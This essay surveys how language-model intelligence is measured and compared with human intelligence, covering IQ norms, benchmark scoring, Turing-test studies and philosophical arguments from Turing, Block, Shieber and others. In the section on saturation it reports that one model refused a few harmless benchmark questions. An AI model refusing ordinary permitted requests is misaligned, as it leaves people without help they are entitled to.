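# Comparing the intelligence of language models with human intelligence, and measuring systems that surpass people

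## What it takes to measure an ability in people and in machines

Psychologists have tested people's mental abilities for more than a century, and computer scientists have tested programs for almost as long as programs have existed. For most of that time, people had little reason to compare the two sets of results. That changed with large language models, because the same system can now take a school examination, an intelligence test and a professional qualifying exam. It is tempting to conclude from its scores that it is less intelligent than a person, as intelligent, or more intelligent. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what such a claim would mean. Their dispute is partly about what intelligence is, and partly about the more mundane matter of how tests get their meaning.

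A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Most current models accept images as well. Developers train the model on a very large body of writing to predict what comes next, one fragment of a word at a time, and then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. To let a model act as well as answer, engineers add a second piece of software, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness. The harness assembles the model's prompts, runs the tools the model requests, such as a web browser or a program interpreter, and returns the results, repeating this until the task is complete. A model working in this way is called an agent. To multiply two long numbers, a model on its own has to work out the product in text, while an agent can write and run a few lines of code. A test score therefore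 measures a model and its harness together, and changing only the harness can change the score.

### Capability and performance

A test records performance, which is what a person or system did under the conditions of that test. The examiner usually wants to know about capability, or what the person or system can do under favourable conditions. Linguists and psychologists often call this competence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that performance can understate or overstate capability. A student may fail from nerves despite knowing the material, or pass by cheating without knowing any of it. Another may be unable to solve a problem in her head but solve it at once with pen and paper.

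Many models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, much as a person uses pen and paper. The user or developer can set how much of this "thinking" they do, and the setting can have a large effect on their scores. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google test made up of tasks that are easy for people, ran the same models at several settings. It grouped the tasks into small sets of near-identical questions and counted a set as solved only if the model was right on every one of sixteen tries. On mathematical and symbolic tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon solved 97.5% of sets with a high thinking setting and 55.1% with a low one. The model was the same in both cases, so an examiner who had seen only the lower figure would have badly underrated it.

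On tasks that depended on looking at a picture, the same change of setting made little difference. The model scored 69.9% at the high setting and 66.8% at the low. Lack of thinking time does not seem to be what holds the model back on these tasks. This doesn't show that the model lacks the capability, since another change, such as adding a tool for enlarging part of the image, might bring it out.

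If a test's questions and answers were in a model's training text, the model can reproduce the answers without being able to solve similar problems, like a student who cheats. Researchers call this contamination, and it can happen unintentionally. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025), a review of about 100 studies of faults in AI testing, lists it as a recurring fault.

### What an IQ score means

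An IQ score gives a person's position within a reference population. The publisher of a test first gives it to a large sample of people, usually in separate age groups, and looks at how widely their raw scores spread. The publisher then converts the raw scores so that the average becomes 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, becomes 15:

IQ = 100 + 15 × z

Here z is how many standard deviations a person's result is above or below the group's average. Someone with an IQ of 115 did better than about 84% of the group, and someone with an IQ of 130 did better than about 98%.

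An IQ score does not measure an absolute amount of anything, so a person who scores 140 can't be said to have twice the intelligence of a person who scores 70. As raw scores rose in many countries during the twentieth century, publishers drew new samples and reset the average to 100. Very high scores also have little data behind them. An IQ of 160 is four standard deviations above the average, a level that roughly one person in 30,000 would reach if scores follow a bell curve, so a sample of a few thousand people will probably include nobody at that level.

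A language model is not part of the reference population. One can still give it the questions, count its correct answers and look up where a person with that count would rank. The result accurately describes the count, but treating it as a measure of the model's intelligence assumes that the questions draw on the same ability in the model as in people. Once a system answers every question correctly, the norms provide no further information about its ability, because they describe only how people differ from one another.

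### What a benchmark score means

AI researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) compares them to standardized tests. A benchmark normally comes with an answer key, the list of answers that count as correct, and sometimes with a human baseline, the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, writes the usual score as a weighted average:

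score = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

R(π, μ) is the result of system π on task μ, E is the average over repeated attempts, and p(μ) is the weight of the task. The formula doesn't include a population. The meaning of an 80% score depends entirely on the tasks chosen, which Burden (2024) illustrates with mazes in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*. A system that solves 80% of a set of mazes is probably better than one that solves 50%, but if the mazes were trivial, neither may be any good. Burden would rather know the largest maze each system can reliably solve, because that figure should stay the same when the tester swaps in easier mazes. But to find it, the tester has to understand what makes a maze hard.

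The scoring rule matters nearly as much as the choice of tasks, because very different scores can correctly describe the same performance. *Humanity's First Exam* groups closely related questions into sets of four and gives each model six attempts at every question. If c of the six attempts are right, the chance that four attempts drawn at random from the six are all right is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(n,4) is the number of ways to pick four things out of n. Suppose a model gets three of the questions right on all six attempts and the last one right on five. It has answered correctly 23 times out of 24, or 96% of the time. If four attempts are drawn for each question, the chance that at least one of the sixteen is right is 100%, but the chance that all sixteen are right is C(5,4)/C(6,4), which is 5/15, or 33%.

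Human baselines need equally close reading because they depend on which questions are kept. Kelly and colleagues gave the lead question of each set to four people, who worked alone with pen and paper and without a calculator, web search or AI. On the 136 lead questions in the final benchmark, individuals answered correctly 90.8% of the time. But the team had already removed every question that fewer than three of the four people solved, along with many that were ambiguous or had a faulty answer in the key. On all 315 candidate questions, people were right 80.3% of the time. Selection also affected the models' scores, since the team kept only questions that at least one model in a trial panel had got wrong at least once. The results therefore do not estimate how often people or models get easy questions wrong in general.

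### Construct validity and saturation

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to. A mathematics test in difficult English, for example, falls short because it partly measures reading. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2022) finds similar problems in the best-known benchmarks of the preceding decade. Researchers came to treat high scores on ImageNet, a collection of photographs to label, and GLUE, a set of English exercises, as progress in general "visual understanding" or "language understanding." No finite and rather arbitrary set of items can represent abilities that broad. The paper does not deny that the benchmarks were useful, but it objects to the broad claims people based on them.

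Validity also depends on who takes the test. Burden imagines giving a well-made human intelligence test to a dog. The dog scores zero, partly because it cannot read, but nobody would conclude that dogs have no intelligence. Psychologists call the formal condition for comparing two groups' scores measurement invariance, and it is far from obvious that people and language models meet it. Burden's practical concern is whether scores predict performance on other tasks. Universities use entrance tests because they expect the results to predict how students will later do on work the test didn't include. That expectation rests on long experience of how abilities correlate in people. There is no comparable experience with language models, which their makers replace every few months.

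A simpler problem is saturation, which happens when the best systems score so high on a benchmark that it no longer separates them. Burden notes that two systems that both score 99% may differ greatly in capability if the test has no questions hard enough to show it. Quanta Magazine describes new benchmarks for language models as "created and solved with clockwork regularity". Saturation also depends on the scoring rule. Kelly and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each solved practically every set of questions at least once, and that they were 6.6 percentage points apart on single attempts. On the sixteen-in-a-row standard, Astra reached 92.4% and Opus 63.0%. Part of that gap comes from Opus refusing a few harmless questions, which counted as failures. If refusals had counted as correct, Opus would have reached 67.4%.

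### Where AI stands in December 2026

In some fields AI systems now produce results beyond any human expert. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, working with the company's model Claude (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof by computer the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

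One question in *Humanity's First Exam* shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models of the same generation from several companies got it wrong. About three-quarters of the wrong answers in the study came from misreading an image. In another 8%, the model missed a detail that the question had changed, and solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. Inability explains only part of the shortfall on the strict standard. On average, about half of it came from questions that a model got right on some attempts and wrong on others.

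Across the candidate questions, people did worst on mathematical and symbolic tasks (76% right) and best on visual ones (84%). The models showed the opposite order, with 98% right on mathematical and symbolic tasks and 83% on visual ones. The two groups' figures come from different sets of questions, so we can compare only the order of the categories. Kelly and colleagues also found the reversal across 19 narrower kinds of task, with a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy. Logical deduction was hardest for people, but the models almost always got it right.

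Results like these raise the question of whether human and machine ability share a scale. If they do, tasks that are hard for people should, at least roughly, be hard for models too. A separate question is how to measure a superhuman system, meaning one that is reliably better than the best human experts at a given task. There are no human norms for performance at that level, and the people who write the answer key may know less than the system they are grading.

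Researchers have taken four main positions on the comparison. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that, by the behavioural standard people use to judge one another's intelligence, current models already have general intelligence, the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks and situations. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, objects that very different processes can produce the same answers, so good evidence of intelligence in a person may not be good evidence in a machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that intelligence falls on a single scale, and expect AI to keep combining superhuman abilities with failures that few people would show. Others, including Hernández-Orallo and Burden, would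 measure each ability separately, by how demanding a task the person or system can handle.

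## The view that behaviour already shows human-level intelligence

Chen and colleagues, two philosophers and two specialists in language and machine learning, argued in the journal *Nature* in February 2026 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had already arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had made the same claim in 2023, in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared the models of the time to ENIAC, a slow machine from 1945 that now counts as the first general-purpose electronic computer. The *Nature* article adds an argument about evidence, and much of that argument goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing.

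### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. In the version that most researchers now call the Turing test, the interrogator talks to a person and a machine and tries to pick out the person.

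The players type so that their bodies are hidden, because Turing wanted to separate intellectual abilities from physical ones. He saw no more sense in penalising a machine for losing a beauty competition than in penalising a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. He admitted that the game was unfair to machines in one respect, since a machine might lose because it thinks very differently from a person, so losing would prove little.

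Some of Turing's contemporaries objected that a machine could produce the right words without thinking. Turing replied that nobody has direct access to other people's thoughts either, and that instead of arguing about it endlessly, we keep to "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Teachers ask follow-up questions to find out whether a student understands a poem or has merely memorised some remarks about it, and Turing thought the same method would work for a machine.

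### The argument from behaviour

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition, that a system has general intelligence if it can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They don't treat this as exact. People clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly doesn't, although it is superhuman at arithmetic, but any precise line between them would be arbitrary. Johnson explains in an article for the University of California that the group looks for breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth within each.

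They next point out that we credit a new colleague with general intelligence because of what she says and how she solves problems, without looking inside her head. No single conversation is conclusive, but the evidence builds up until her intelligence is the best explanation for it. They argue that if a machine's behaviour provides the same kind of evidence, we should draw the same conclusion unless we have a good reason not to.

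The last step compares amounts of evidence. Very few people could win a medal at a mathematical olympiad and also solve doctoral-level problems in several other subjects, yet we don't doubt the general intelligence of those who can't. The models have therefore given us more evidence than we ask of any individual person. Chen's summary, which Johnson quotes, is conditional: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." (LLM is short for large language model.)

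Some critics argue that we have a good reason to treat machines differently from people. Tim Maudlin does so with the example of an enormous look-up table that gives the right answers without any intelligence, and a reply in *Nature* by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus is another objection of this kind. Other critics accept the inference from behaviour to intelligence for the sake of argument, but question its starting definition.

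### Three tiers of evidence

The paper sorts the evidence into three levels by how demanding it is. The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. The paper argued in February 2026 that the best models had met the first two standards. It did not treat the third as necessary for human-level intelligence, since almost nobody would meet it.

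At the time, AI systems had achieved little at that level. Philosophers discussed the article in the comments under Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, where one reader quoted a new paper on AI solutions to open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to the paper, any of these questions "could have been easily dispatched by the right expert".

By the end of the year, that description no longer fitted the best results. An OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, followed in November. These results seriously weaken the objection that models only recombine patterns from their training text and so must fail on new problems. They also make it harder to generalise from the experience of Ben Goertzel, a researcher who helped popularise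 the term AGI. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), that everything OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did for him was something he could do himself, but more slowly.

It is less clear which system deserves the credit. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports Levent Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof, in which he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. On that account, the mathematician and the model made the breakthrough together. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that an unreleased model found the Navier–Stokes proof and GPT-6 Astra helped to check it, so the discovery doesn't show what Astra could have done alone. Both results are also in mathematics, while the third tier covers science more widely. Still,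 the argument for human-level intelligence never depended on this tier, so if it is sound now, it was already sound in February.

### How GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test

The best-known evidence at the conversational level is a Turing test study by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) first reported that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 convinced interrogators it was the human 73% of the time. The final version of the study is *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026).

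The players were 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each game, an interrogator used a split screen to chat with a person and a machine at the same time, for up to five minutes, and then decided which was the person. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages. A machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator chose it as the human, so guessing would produce a rate of 50%.

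Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with two prompts. The minimal prompt contained an instruction to convince the interrogator that the model was human, along with background such as recent news. The persona prompt added a character to play, an introverted 19-year-old who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included the older OpenAI model GPT-4o and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules. The win rates were as follows.

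| System and prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Turing had forecast that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes, which means the machine would win at least 30% of the time. GPT-4.5 exceeded 30% even with the minimal prompt. With the persona prompt, interrogators judged it to be the human more often than they chose the real person. Interrogators were still wrong more often than right about the language models when they had more time. In a later experiment with 205 people and a fixed fifteen minutes, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa 56%, while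 ELIZA's win rate fell to 17%.

As evidence of intelligence, though, the result is weaker than the headline figure suggests. Giving GPT-4.5 a persona roughly doubled its win rate but did not double its intelligence, and GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a far less capable program. This is partly because interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude to be an AI. Not knowing something was among the better signs that a player was human, and Benjamin Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making mistakes as a person would. Turing had expected machines to make deliberate errors in arithmetic, and in his sample dialogue the answer to a sum comes after thirty seconds and is wrong by 100.

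Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures how humanlike a system seems, and that intelligence is no longer enough to seem human. This weakens the *Nature* argument only a little, because its conversational tier requires only an adequate conversation, which is easier than beating a person at seeming human, and its expert tier doesn't depend on imitation. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) later ran 72,191 similar tests on a wider range of tasks, including writing captions, associating words and predicting where people look in a picture.

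### What the authors do not require

Chen and colleagues spend much of their article rejecting requirements for general intelligence that they think critics apply only to machines. They argue that it can't require perfection, because people have false memories and biases, or mastery of every subject, because no person has that. It doesn't have to include every ability found in nature either. An octopus can control each of its eight arms independently, and we don't think less of human intelligence because we can't. Chen and colleagues also see no reason why an intelligent system should work like a brain.

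General intelligence also does not have to be superintelligence, or intelligence beyond the human level, although popular use of "AGI" often blurs the two. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that generality and level are separate dimensions. A calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general but barely articulate. The blog post *Turing cycles* criticises Chen and colleagues for inviting the confusion by moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that makes readers think of science-fiction robots.

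Three of the conditions they reject have caused more argument.

Chen and colleagues argue that requiring a body for intelligence is an anthropocentric bias. They point out that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. The philosopher Daniel Story, in a comment on the Daily Nous post about their article, found this puzzling because they had defined general intelligence by the tasks that humans can do, and some of those tasks involve moving about and handling things. An alien without a body might well be intelligent, but not generally intelligent by their definition.

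I think the objection is right about the wording, but the authors can repair it.

They called the definition a starting point, and it is limited to "cognitive" tasks, and to "almost all" of those rather than every one. A person who becomes paralysed can no longer do many tasks but keeps their general intelligence, so bodily skill can't be essential to it. Leaving out bodily skill narrows the claim to tasks that a system can do through text, images and software.

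Will Conner, another commenter there, thinks the case for a body rests on feedback rather than limbs. In his view, general intelligence requires a system to receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, which Hawking did. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that places an agent in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, so it must discover both the rules and the goal. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that kept the model's reasoning from one step to the next. These scores are some evidence that an agent can adapt to feedback in a simulated environment without having a body, although the physical world is much messier.

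Chen and colleagues concede that models don't form independent goals, and that even agents usually act only when a user gives them a task. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which they imagine answering accurately but only when asked. A commenter on Leiter Reports makes the fullest objection, arguing that behaviour is intelligent only in relation to a goal, and that a calculator's goals belong to its user. In a new and open-ended situation, the commenter says, nobody has specified the task, so a generally intelligent system would have to decide for itself what was worth doing. The commenter also calls the oracle a poor comparison, because the Greeks believed that a god with his own purposes spoke through it.

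Another reader replied that reasoning models do set themselves intermediate goals and return to them after reaching a dead end. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep their products from developing unexpected goals, so models may lack such goals by design. This is only a partial answer, since the intermediate goals still serve a purpose that somebody else supplied. A better reply separates initiative from judgment. If a woman lost all her initiative but still answered every question as well as before, we would probably say she had kept her intelligence. Choosing a worthwhile problem is a cognitive task that falls under the paper's definition, but a user can ask a model to choose one and see whether it chooses well.

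One objection is that children learn words from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of text. Defenders of the view answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, disagrees. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than we have and would learn and reason much better. A commenter on Leiter Reports likens comparing language models with people to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, setting its path beside a bird's, and announcing that we have achieved flight.

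The chess example works for abilities that a system already has. It works less well for generality, which partly concerns tasks that are new to the system, because a slow learner would fail at those for a long time. The best answer in defence of the view is to distinguish the slow training that produces a model from the finished model's learning during a task. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That is quick learning by human standards, leaving aside what the model learned beforehand. People also bring years of experience to the test, but they have read far less text. The ARC Prize organisation, which runs the benchmark, warns that even a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

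### Whether people are general

Chen and colleagues assume that people have general intelligence, and their argument depends on this. They acknowledge that some researchers deny it, and call the denial coherent and interesting, but set it aside as too far from most discussion of AI. They add that Turing would have shared their assumption. In the comments on Daily Nous, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran doubts that he would have. Turing had a precise idea of a universal computer, one that can imitate any other computer given the right program and enough time and memory, but Easwaran sees no sign that he thought of intelligence as universal in that way. The deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun goes further and holds that human intelligence is specialised.

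Chen's conditional wording provides an answer. If people's abilities are broad but not truly general, one can drop the word "general" and still ask whether the models' abilities are as broad as a person's. The argument depends on comparing models with people, which is still possible even if nobody meets a stricter standard.

The reply works less well against *Turing cycles*, which describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities". If that is right, a model can match people on some abilities and fall short on others, and the question in the *Nature* headline has no single answer. Chen and colleagues could respond that many useful concepts are like this. One commenter on Leiter Reports cites Wittgenstein's example of the word "game", which everybody can use without being able to define it exactly. But we agree about clear cases of games because they resemble other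 games closely enough. A system that proves famous theorems and miscounts coffee mugs resembles an intelligent person in some ways and not in others, and we can't determine from the concept alone how much weight to give the similarities and the differences.

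## The view that equal answers do not show equal intelligence

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produced it. In one of his examples, a man plays two of the world's best chess players at once, with the black pieces against the first and the white pieces against the second. He plays brilliantly in both games by waiting for the first player's move, playing it against the second, and carrying the second's reply back to the first. Once we know his method, we can't judge his intelligence from his moves, however good they are. If Block is right, Chen and colleagues can't infer a model's intelligence from its answers without asking how it arrives at them.

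### Block's look-up table

Block argued against a refined version of Turing's idea, in which conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He described a machine that has this capacity but, in his view, no intelligence.

The number of conversations that two people can type in an hour is enormous but finite. In principle, a large team could write down every conversation in which one side makes sense throughout, perhaps by imagining how Block's Aunt Bertha would reply. The machine stores the list. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the second line. After the interrogator's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and types the fourth. It can go on like this for the whole hour, and every reply will be sensible. Block concludes that the machine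 "has the intelligence of a toaster", and he credits any clever pun it makes to the programmer who thought of it.

Block allows that a machine could be intelligent without thinking as people do. He imagines Martians who write for our journals but whose minds work quite differently from ours, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He also thinks that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own even though somebody designed it, just as a child's intelligence is its own even if the parents worked hard to bring it about. He objects to the table because, like the chess player, it only repeats what somebody else came up with.

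Block roughly estimated that an hour's conversation would require 10^1500 stored strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He didn't see this as a problem, because he was attacking a definition, which an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute.

### Where the behaviour comes from

Tim Maudlin, writing on Daily Nous, uses the lookup table to object to the definition of intelligence that Chen and colleagues start from. He argues that a large enough table could do any task that a person can do through a keyboard, so intelligence can't be the ability to do those tasks.

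Maudlin has a second argument, which doesn't depend on the table. He agrees that we infer other people's intelligence as the best explanation of their behaviour, but the best explanation has to take account of everything we know, including where the behaviour came from. We understand intelligence first from our own case, and we credit others with it when we think they are doing something similar. That is likely if we know the answers came from a human being with a normal brain and no phone, and less likely if we know that a team of engineers built a machine to produce them. He compares this to buying fruit, where a glance is normally enough to tell that a piece of fruit grew on a plant, but not once we learn that many people have been making convincing imitations. Maudlin would more readily accept a silicon-based alien's behaviour as evidence of intelligence, because the alien would presumably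 have evolved.

This is a serious answer to Chen and colleagues, who asked for a good reason to treat machines differently. It supports starting with more doubt about a machine than about a person. It does not establish how much more, or why further evidence could never remove the doubt, as cutting the fruit open can for a shopper who suspects a fake. When another commenter asked Maudlin whether any performance, however good, could persuade him, he said no, because of the table. He answered the objection that the table would be impossibly large by saying that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce mostly good answers without being larger than the universe. That reply assumes the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

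Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argues that we explain human behaviour by intelligence because we have no complete account of how minds produce it. Vannacci argues that we do have such an account for language models, since their makers trained them to predict text, and this explains what they do without any mention of understanding.

The weakness of this argument is that "predicting text" describes only the task a model performs. *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes that such a description leaves open which algorithm the model uses. To continue the text "347 + 702 =", a model could recall the sum from its training or carry out the addition. Both count as prediction, but only the second would help with a sum it had never seen. Similarly, a full account of the brain in terms of nerve cells would not show that people lack intelligence.

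### The reply in *Nature* and the experiment behind it

The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, the behavioural researcher Valerio Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a short reply to Chen and colleagues in *Nature*. The longer version is *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and colleagues have replaced this with high scores on tests that developers can train their models for.

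Their deeper complaint is that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In 1964 two psychologists trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and the birds could then do this with pictures they had never seen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that pigeons can reason flexibly. It does show that the birds weren't just remembering the old pictures, though how far their skill extends remains uncertain.

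Quattrociocchi, Capraro and a third colleague had already set out a theory of the difference in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The paper describes a language model as walking through a vast graph of transitions between pieces of text, without forming beliefs about the world. It lists seven points at which human and machine judgement diverge, including experience, causal reasoning and awareness of one's own uncertainty. The description of the walk is weaker evidence of a difference than it seems, because a program that adds correctly and prints its answer one digit at a time also follows a path through such a graph.

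The *Nature* reply relies on an experiment by Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), reported in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*. They asked six models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek to classify 2,286 English-language news sites as reliable or unreliable from the text of their homepages. They then compared the results with the ratings of NewsGuard, a company whose experts assess news sites by fixed criteria. Each model agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. The models did worse on the reliable sites. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick classified 35% of these as unreliable, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 32%. The models also rejected reliable right-leaning sites more often than other reliable sites.

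Some of the models judged outlets almost as accurately from the web address alone as from the homepage. Loru and colleagues measured accuracy by the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls with both false alarms and misses. GPT scored 0.79 with the homepage and 0.77 with only the web address, and Gemini scored 0.86 and 0.78. The models had evidently learned much about the outlets' reputations beforehand. A well-read person could also judge a famous newspaper by its name, but agreement with the experts is still poor evidence that a model assessed the page it was given.

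A separate experiment compared the criteria that people and agents use to judge news sites. Fifty Italian speakers with no training in fact-checking chose five of six criteria and ranked them. Each then browsed six Italian sites, reading up to two articles on each, and decided whether the site was reliable. Agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps, and the results overlap on 27 sites. People and agents both ranked factual accuracy first. The agents also consistently ranked openness about ownership in their top three, while people rarely chose it and cared more about manipulative language and professional writing.

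Quattrociocchi and colleagues summarise the study as showing that models often reached the same verdicts as human evaluators by different criteria. That combines two separate results. The models' verdicts mostly matched those of NewsGuard's experts, but Loru and colleagues compared the models' criteria with those of the Italian volunteers, whose verdicts often differed from the models'. The agents rejected 77% of the sites that the volunteers trusted. The volunteers did about as well as chance when measured against NewsGuard. The longer version of the *Nature* reply adds that people often withheld judgement when the evidence was mixed while models stayed confident, but in this experiment everybody had to answer yes or no.

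Such experiments are also limited in what they can show about mechanism, because a model's list of criteria is part of its output and may not be what determined the verdict. People, too, are often wrong about their own reasons. Loru and colleagues suggest that people put accuracy first because they understand the content, and that models do so through associations between words, but the rankings would look the same either way. Where the rankings differ, the agents came closer to the practice of professional fact-checkers, who check who owns a site. The experiment covered 50 people, 27 sites and one model, so the result is suggestive at most.

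*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reviews an experiment by Jang and colleagues that gives better evidence that people and models process sentences differently. People and models rated how natural a set of sentences sounded, including some that machine translation had made awkward. With no picture, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.89. Showing a picture before the sentence left people's ratings largely unchanged but moved the models' ratings towards the middle of the scale. Jang and colleagues suggest that people can set the picture aside when they judge a sentence, while for a model it affects the processing of everything that follows. The two groups responded differently to the same change in conditions, which is harder to explain away than a difference in the reasons they state. This doesn't make the model's way of judging sentences unintelligent. Lappin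 thinks some of these differences arise because models can retain more and so have less need to filter.

### What later results have overtaken

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also wrote that language models struggled with long tasks, had no lasting goals, relied on people to set up and check their work, and became unreliable outside carefully prepared tests. They were unimpressed by AI solutions to some of Erdős's problems. Citing the mathematician Terence Tao, they attributed the solutions to quickly searching and recombining known techniques, and added that some Erdős problems are open only because few people have tried them.

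Nobody could say that of the Riemann hypothesis, and if its proof recombines known techniques, recombination is no longer much of a limitation. The remark about long tasks is also out of date, since agents now often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

The complaint about reliability has held up better. Models still get some of the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam* right on one attempt and wrong on the next, and GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness built for it. The models also still lack goals of their own, though Chen and colleagues deny that intelligence requires them. New test results can make particular processes less likely, but they can't refute the argument that equal answers can come from unequal processes, because that argument is about what test results mean.

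### Why no machine could be such a table

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber worked out how long a machine that only memorises could keep up a conversation. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), he assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries about five bits of information, or 16.7 bits a second. Every extra second therefore multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. If the machine's store is a sphere, the longest test it can pass is

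t = log₂(αr³) / β

where r is the radius of the store, α converts r³ into the number of bits the store can hold, and β is the 16.7 bits a second.

Shieber first supposes that the machine has a store as large as the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume, a unit vastly smaller than an atom. The machine would last 36.6 seconds. Making the universe ten times wider would add only 0.6 seconds. The limit falls to about 27 seconds when he includes the time needed to fetch replies, since no signal travels faster than light. With a more realistic store, a mile in radius and holding a terabit per cubic centimetre, the limit is 5.6 seconds.

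The calculation doesn't refute Block's argument, because he needed the table only to be imaginable. It does matter for the argument from evidence, because Chen and colleagues ask what best explains the behaviour of real systems, and a complete table can't explain a real system's hour of sensible conversation.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doesn't accept that Block's table would be unintelligent. Suppose scientists had a program with all the abilities of a human mind, and another program mechanically converted it into a table by working out every reply in advance, as programmers often store results to save time. McDermott argues that if the original was intelligent, we can't assume that the faster version isn't. A defender of Block could answer that the thinking happened while the table was being filled. The same could be said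 of language models, since people did the thinking that went into the training text.

A partial table is a more realistic worry. Block suggested that a fairly small stock of conversations, together with tricks like ELIZA's, might do as well as an ordinary person. A language model could likewise combine remembered answers with shortcuts. The natural test is to give it new problems, because a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 can't give the answer to 13 × 12. But *Representation in large language models* points out that it can be hard to know whether a problem is new to a model.

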